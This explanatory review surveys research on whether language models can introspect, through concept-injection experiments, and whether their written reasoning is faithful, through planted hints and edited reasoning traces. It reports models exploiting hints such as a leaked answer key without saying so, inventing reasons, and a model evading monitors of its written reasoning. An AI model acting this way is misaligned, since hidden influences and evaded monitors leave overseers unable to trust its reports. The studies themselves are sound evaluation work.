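To check a model's report of an inner state, an examiner needs to know what the state is, but the probe she uses to find out may be wrong. In concept injection, she creates the state herself by adding the activation pattern of a known concept, such as bread, to a running model. She then asks the model whether it notices anything. She knows the right answer because she chose the concept, and the model can't get it from the text of the conversation, which is the same as in a run where she added nothing. If a model says in ordinary conversation that it is thinking about bread, nobody can tell whether that is true, and an earlier mention of food may have prompted the report.

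### Planting a concept

The procedure has four steps:

1. The examiner asks the model to tell her about bread and records its activations at one layer just before it replies. She subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is the pattern for *bread*.
2. While the model reads the test question, she adds the pattern to its activations at that layer. They change from *h* to *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the pattern and α is the strength. In most versions she keeps adding it while the model answers.
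3. The question explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. She repeats the question without an injection and counts how often the model claims to detect one anyway.

Suppose a layer had only three activations instead of thousands, with values of (2, 7, 1) for *bread* and an average of (2, 3, 1) for other words. Subtracting the average gives the pattern (0, 4, 0). Adding this pattern at strength 2 changes activations of (5, 1, 3) to (5, 9, 3). Some researchers, as in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), first scale the pattern to a length of one, so a strength of 4 can produce changes of different sizes in different papers.

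The runs without an injection are essential because a model that always said yes would detect every injection.

### What Claude models reported

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when concepts were injected at the best layer and strength. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected concept, and only then name it. Requiring this order excludes cases where the model learns of the injection by reading its own output. In one such case, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and then changed its answer.

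The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. An examiner therefore learns much more when a model reports an injection than when it denies one. If a model detects 20 of 100 injections and gives no false alarms in another 100 trials without one, all 20 of its reports are right, but 80 of its 180 denials are wrong.

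Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers. The model often missed weak injections, while very strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Even at moderate strengths, it could deny an injection while showing its effects. After an injection of *ocean*, it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

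Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to be inferred from the model's own output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. If he injected the concept *love* and asked what the model was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the injection made that word likely. He therefore asks whether the model detects anything, because answering yes takes a further step. He regards such an answer as indirect evidence for the representation and says he hasn't demonstrated it directly.

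He also checked two simpler explanations. The first was that injections might make a model answer yes to anything, but they didn't increase the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The second was that the model might report a detection only because doing so let it mention the concept. But Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

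The explanation in the prompt mattered more. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

### Planted thoughts, visible text and intended words

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence. In separate runs, he asked the model what word it was thinking about and what the sentence said. All the models answered both questions correctly more often than chance, so the injection hadn't simply replaced what they read. He doesn't find this very surprising, because earlier research showed that later layers hold information more abstract than the words themselves. The Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

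In a third experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injections to the model. He asked it for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote its reply himself, using an unrelated word such as *bread*. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected *bread* while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting *bread* after the reply, did not have this effect.

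The model therefore seems to check a reply partly against its earlier activations, which is useful for noticing when someone else has written the reply for it. But the check can be fooled, and the invented reasons show that a report can depend on an internal state and still include false details. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than in the first two experiments, so it probably relies on a different mechanism.

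Finally, Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activations resembled the pattern for *aquariums* more closely when the models were told to think about them, though some trace usually appeared even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. He notes that this control may not require introspection. A network can carry a word forward from the instructions without representing that it is doing so.

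He also notes that he used only a few prompts, that models never encounter injections in training or normal use, and that an injected pattern may carry meanings besides the intended one. The Claude models differ in too many ways for him to tell why some did better. The experiments verify that a model detected an injection and named the concept correctly, but they don't verify the rest of its reply, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

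### Noticing something without knowing what

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude because they have no access to its activations. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, up to 54% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection, but at most 14% named the concept correctly. Llama's highest figures were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the control runs, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

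*Apple* made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. It was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess a common, concrete word.

The evidence that wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected concept is weaker than it looks. The grading model had instructions to accept any answer in the same area of meaning, such as *weather* for *lightning*, and to mark only clearly unrelated words as wrong. The wrong guesses therefore look unrelated partly because related ones were counted as correct. The low rate of correct names doesn't have this problem, since lenient grading can only raise it.

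Two further experiments separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, Qwen said it detected an injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was at later layers. In the other experiment, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. These results suggest that many correct names appear because the injection keeps pushing the model towards the word as it answers.

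The choice of concept still affects whether a model detects it, even if the model can't identify it. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as *justice* and *betrayal*. Macar, Yang and colleagues used only the pattern planted for each concept to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would detect it in at least 32% of trials. Their predictions were 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked an injected model whether a different model, shown only in a transcript, had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. This looks like a tendency to say yes to such questions. They therefore focused on layers where the two rates differed. Even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of replies and said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a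 cow in 16%. It still claimed to detect its own injections more often than it made either claim.

In an earlier version of the paper, they treated the gap between the two questions as evidence that models have direct access to their states. They have since lost confidence in this. The question about the other model came in a longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, its yes answers at early layers fell by about as much.

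### When only the prompt pushes the concept

In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model could succeed just by noticing that *something* is odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt begins with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every reply. They then asked the usual question about injected thoughts. The table shows, for each of three of their five models, the share of trials on which it claimed an injection.

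| Model | Nothing added | Concept injected | Concept pushed by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma would pass a test that used only the first two columns, but it claimed an injection over four times as often when the prompt alone pushed the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections with few false alarms, but they also mistook prompts for injections.

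Singh and colleagues then explained prompt manipulation to the model and offered it as a third answer. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of real injections and called 38% prompt manipulations. In the prompted trials, it answered "injection" 17% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 28% of the time, and in most of the rest it said that nothing had happened. Its answers leaned slightly in the right direction, but too weakly to be relied on.

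These mistakes can be interpreted in more than one way. A prompt about an obsession with bread changes the activations too, so a model that reports an unusual thought about bread may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent a state without knowing where it came from. They argue that success in the two-answer test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it.

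The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. For Llama 3.1 70B, Singh and colleagues used layer 2, where the model detected injections most accurately. Almost the whole network then processes the injected pattern, much as it would an unusual word in the prompt. An injection two thirds of the way through the network, as in Opus 4.1, might be easier to tell apart from a prompt.

### Looking for the detector

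If a model has a separate process for detecting injections, researchers should be able to find and change it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a process in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it isn't a fully independent check on his results.

They found "gate" features that are active by default and push the model towards answering no. After an injection, very many features in earlier layers respond to the unusual activations and suppress the gates. This resembles a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default refusal.

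Macar and colleagues tested the gates by injecting a concept while returning the gates to their usual activity. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they also made the model start its reply by claiming a detection, so that it only had to name the concept, the same change lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In runs with no injection, giving the gates the activity they show after an injection made the model claim a detection in up to 25% of trials. Detection and naming therefore rely on largely different parts of the network, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two.

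The ability also depends on training. The table shows how often three versions of Gemma claimed an injection.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| After training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version can't tell the two kinds of trial apart. In OLMo, a different model whose training stages are all public, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after training on good answers alone.

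The last row suggests that assistants also learn to deny having inner states, which hides some of what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found another sign of this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation and asked about it later. According to Macar and colleagues, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain no sign of an injection.

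### Where was the injection?

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a tendency to say yes helps little. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of that word or answer "none". The researchers count the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice, so the model's own reply can't influence the result, and no second model has to grade it.

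Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, while a random choice among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These scores are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. False alarms were much more common than in Lindsey's experiments. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama named a position in 87% of trials without an injection.

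Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from one position in the text to another. One group, in the middle layers, affects whether the model reports any position. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helps select which position it reports. When the researchers combined the first group's output from an injection at one word with the second group's output from an injection at another, the answer usually matched the second group's injection. This evidence is direct because the researchers changed the model's own heads, whereas Macar and colleagues had identified their features with a separately trained approximation of parts of the network.

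In one of their controls, which resembles the prompt-only condition, they replaced a listed word with the concept's name and injected nothing. The models rarely reported that word's position, so an out-of-place word is not enough to produce the effect. But a single word influences a model much less than a page of instructions about an obsession, so this control doesn't explain why Gemma mistook those instructions for an injection.

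Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can also be introspection. On Lindsey's criteria, they say, detecting an internal change qualifies if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's output and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. This is a reasonable answer to someone who accepts those criteria. It doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter demand for a representation *of* the state, because gates that respond to unusual activations could work like an alarm, which goes off without representing what triggered it.

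The mechanistic work makes it unlikely that the models are just saying yes more often, and it shows that the reports depend on identifiable parts of the network. Researchers could find out what those parts respond to by giving Gemma the prompts about an obsession and measuring the activity of the gates. If the prompts suppress the gates as much as injections do, the gates respond to oddity in general. Singh and colleagues would also want to see the model use the signal for something else, such as expressing less confidence in an answer after a disturbance.

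### From noticing a disturbance to listing knowledge

An injected concept is a large, temporary change to the activations, and the prompt tells the model to look for it. Most of what belongs in an inventory of a model's knowledge is stored in the weights and doesn't affect the activations until a question calls for it. A model could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to say how many theorems it knows. It could also produce an accurate inventory without detecting any injections, if it recalled facts well when asked about one subject at a time.

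Naming is the weaker of the two abilities and the closer to what an inventory requires. Qwen's *apple* is a fluent answer to a question about its own state, but it is usually a guess. If a model fills gaps in an inventory the same way, its entries will favour common things, and the wording won't show which ones it made up.

A model's report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about what the model knows. For example, strengthening the features in Gemma 2 that respond to familiar names made it invent facts about unfamiliar people. So even when a model's claim to know something comes from a real internal signal, an examiner still has to ask for the fact and check the answer.

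## Checking what models say about their own reasoning

An examiner who doubts an entry in an inventory might ask the model how it arrived at that entry. Psychologists have found that people answer such questions about their own reasoning readily and often wrongly. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers were shown four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

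In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as *ocean* and *moon*, then were asked to name things such as a detergent. On average, memorizing a relevant pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (here, the brand name *Tide*) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but when they explained their choices they said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

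Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by observing the actual causes. In one experiment that supports this, students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports showed no sign of special access to what had influenced them.

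Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their experiments have limits. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Participants also explained their choices seconds or minutes after making them. Someone trained to pay attention to a decision, and interrupted in the middle of it, might explain it more accurately.

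### Before the answer and after it

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Each new word a model writes depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can help produce the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it.

An explanation is faithful if it names what led to the answer. In a faithful chain of thought, the written steps must affect the answer and must not leave out anything else that affected it. Suppose the prompt for a chemistry question says a professor favours option C, and the model chooses C but gives only a chemical argument. If it would have chosen B without that remark, its reasoning is unfaithful, even if the argument is sound and C is correct. Faithfulness also differs from honesty, which the MASK benchmark measures by whether a model's statement matches its belief.

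### Planting a hint

Researchers seldom know everything that influenced a model's answer, so they add an influence they know about and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They put misleading cues in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

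Young's version has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The hint counts as an influence only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. For those answers, a judge decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number of answers that pass step 4 divided by the number that pass step 3. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

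| Answer after the hint | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 48 |
| Changed to the hinted option | 30 | 12 |
| Changed to another option | 10 | 6 |

The disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. Using all 100 questions would give 66%, but most of those mentions come from answers the hint didn't change, where the model may have mentioned the hint only to reject it. Leaving out a hint that made no difference also isn't unfaithful.

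This filter isn't perfect, because some of the 30 answers might have changed to the hinted option anyway. In the detergent experiment, Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by estimating how many students each word pair had influenced. They subtracted the number who gave the expected word without the pair from the number who gave it with the pair, then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244% for different words, so for some, far more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected. Young doesn't make this correction, although he reduced random changes by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

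### How often models mention the hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more complete. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

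Young gave similar hints to 12 models with publicly available weights. Across 498 questions, the hints in the table below changed 10,276 answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other models.

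| What the hint tells the model | Changed answers | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
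| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A sixth hint put the wrong option first, using position as a cue, like the stockings on the far right. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The phrase search counts any mention, such as "the professor said", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the phrase search counts it as disclosure but Claude may not. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest disclosure rate of the 12 models by phrase search (98.9%) but ranks only seventh with Claude as the judge (68.3%). Young compared the methods with each other but not with human labels, so we can't tell which is more accurate. He also cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters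 for the three judges, so they could miss an acknowledgement near the end of a long chain of thought.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. The increase is poor evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, his judge was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed. A disclosure rate should always come with the wording of the hints and the name of the judge.

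The result also depends on whether the judge reads the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed, again from 12 models with public weights. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A judge who read only the final answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases. The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, so leaving out the hint isn't necessarily concealment.

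Closed models have similar problems. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), researchers gave three of them misleading hints on medical questions. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. These rates seem to include cases where the hint didn't change the answer, so they aren't directly comparable with Young's. But the hints changed most answers, with rates ranging from 72% for ChatGPT to 82% for Gemini.

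### Planting the reasoning itself

Researchers can add a hint to the prompt to see what a model's written reasoning leaves out, and they can edit the reasoning itself to test whether it affects the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of ordinary replies. They then inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning, as if the model had written that it should leave Einstein out. One version gave the mild reason that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name, and the other gave the extreme reason that he was human and the model hated humans.

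Across 50 such lists, the insertions usually worked. The researchers then asked the model why it had left the item out, and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, mild reason | Disclosure, extreme reason | Disclosure, mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
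| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The first two columns are good evidence that written reasoning can steer an answer. The last two are harder to interpret, because Hao and colleagues appear to have included runs in which the item was still on the list. With the mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out in only 56.4% of runs. If all its disclosures came from those runs, its disclosure rate among them would be 35.3/56.4, or 63%. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason to only 7%, so disclosure of extreme reasons is low with either denominator.

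These failures don't seem to come from a lack of access to inner states. One reply that disclosed the reason described what the model's private reasoning contained, so the model had access to that text in at least that case. Models often gave harmless explanations instead, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Training that discourages hateful statements might make a model unwilling to repeat the extreme reason. That would explain why models disclosed the mild reason more often, but it wouldn't make their other explanations true.

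### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also compare an explanation with the computation inside the network. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

To trace the real computation, the researchers broke the model's activations into features. They worked backwards from the output 95 to find which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had contributed to those. To learn what each feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when the feature was active.

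They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, with a feature for totals near 92. The other computed the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to a total ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the last-digit feature. It is active in some academic citations, where the model can predict the year of publication by adding a journal's volume number to the year before its first volume. In one citation, they replaced the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 = 18.

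Claude's explanation was partly right, because it combined the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But Claude also said it carried the 1, and the researchers found that it made a rough estimate instead. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who give a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. If Claude had written out the schoolbook steps before answering, it might have used them, and the same explanation could have been faithful.

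Even on short prompts, the tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it is better evidence that the two paths exist than that nothing else contributed to the answer. A researcher also needs a few hours to make sense of the tracing for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Steps that are hard to leave out

Hint tests may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer, such as one attributed to a professor, without writing anything down, so its written reasoning can easily omit the hint. But if a problem takes more steps than the model can do internally, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. A reader can then follow at least part of what produced the answer.

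This argument works best when the model has no other way to reach the right answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt included a suggested answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and invented steps leading to it. But when Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it described, taking the square root of 64. A hard question doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, and an examiner should keep the answer out of the prompt.

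In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra could evade its monitors of written reasoning, mostly in tests where the model was told to try. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument about hard tasks, although it comes from the model's developer.

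Incomplete reasoning can also help an examiner detect a habit. Suppose a model mentions a forbidden answer key in 40% of the cases where it uses one. If its omissions are independent, the chance that it mentions the key at least once in ten such cases is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. But a single answer that doesn't mention the key is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. And if the model never mentions a particular kind of influence, reading more of its reasoning won't help detect it.

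### Asking how a model knows an entry

Suppose a model lists Everett, Massachusetts, as Vannevar Bush's birthplace and says it remembers this from a biography. It may only be giving the explanation a person typically would. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that models can report and reason with a small set of their internal representations, but can't report most of their processing. Anthropic adds that this set isn't involved in recalling simple facts. If so, the model can't describe most of the process that supplied the birthplace.

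The examiner should therefore check the birthplace itself and give little weight to the story about the biography. She also shouldn't reject the entry just because the story is false, since Claude got the sum right even though its explanation was partly wrong.

An evaluator can test some of a model's explanations by changing the evidence they cite. Suppose a model says that a company began in 1987 because a brochure in the prompt mentions its 40th anniversary in 2027. The evaluator can change *40th* to *30th* and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still answers 1987, it probably didn't need the brochure. If it answers 1997, the brochure affects its answer, although other things may too.

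A claim about training is much harder to test, because she would need the training data and probably a retrained model. Finding the biography there would show only that the model could have learned the fact from it. Similarly, a web page that a model cites when search is on may support the entry even if the model could have given the fact without it. To find out, she has to ask again without the page.
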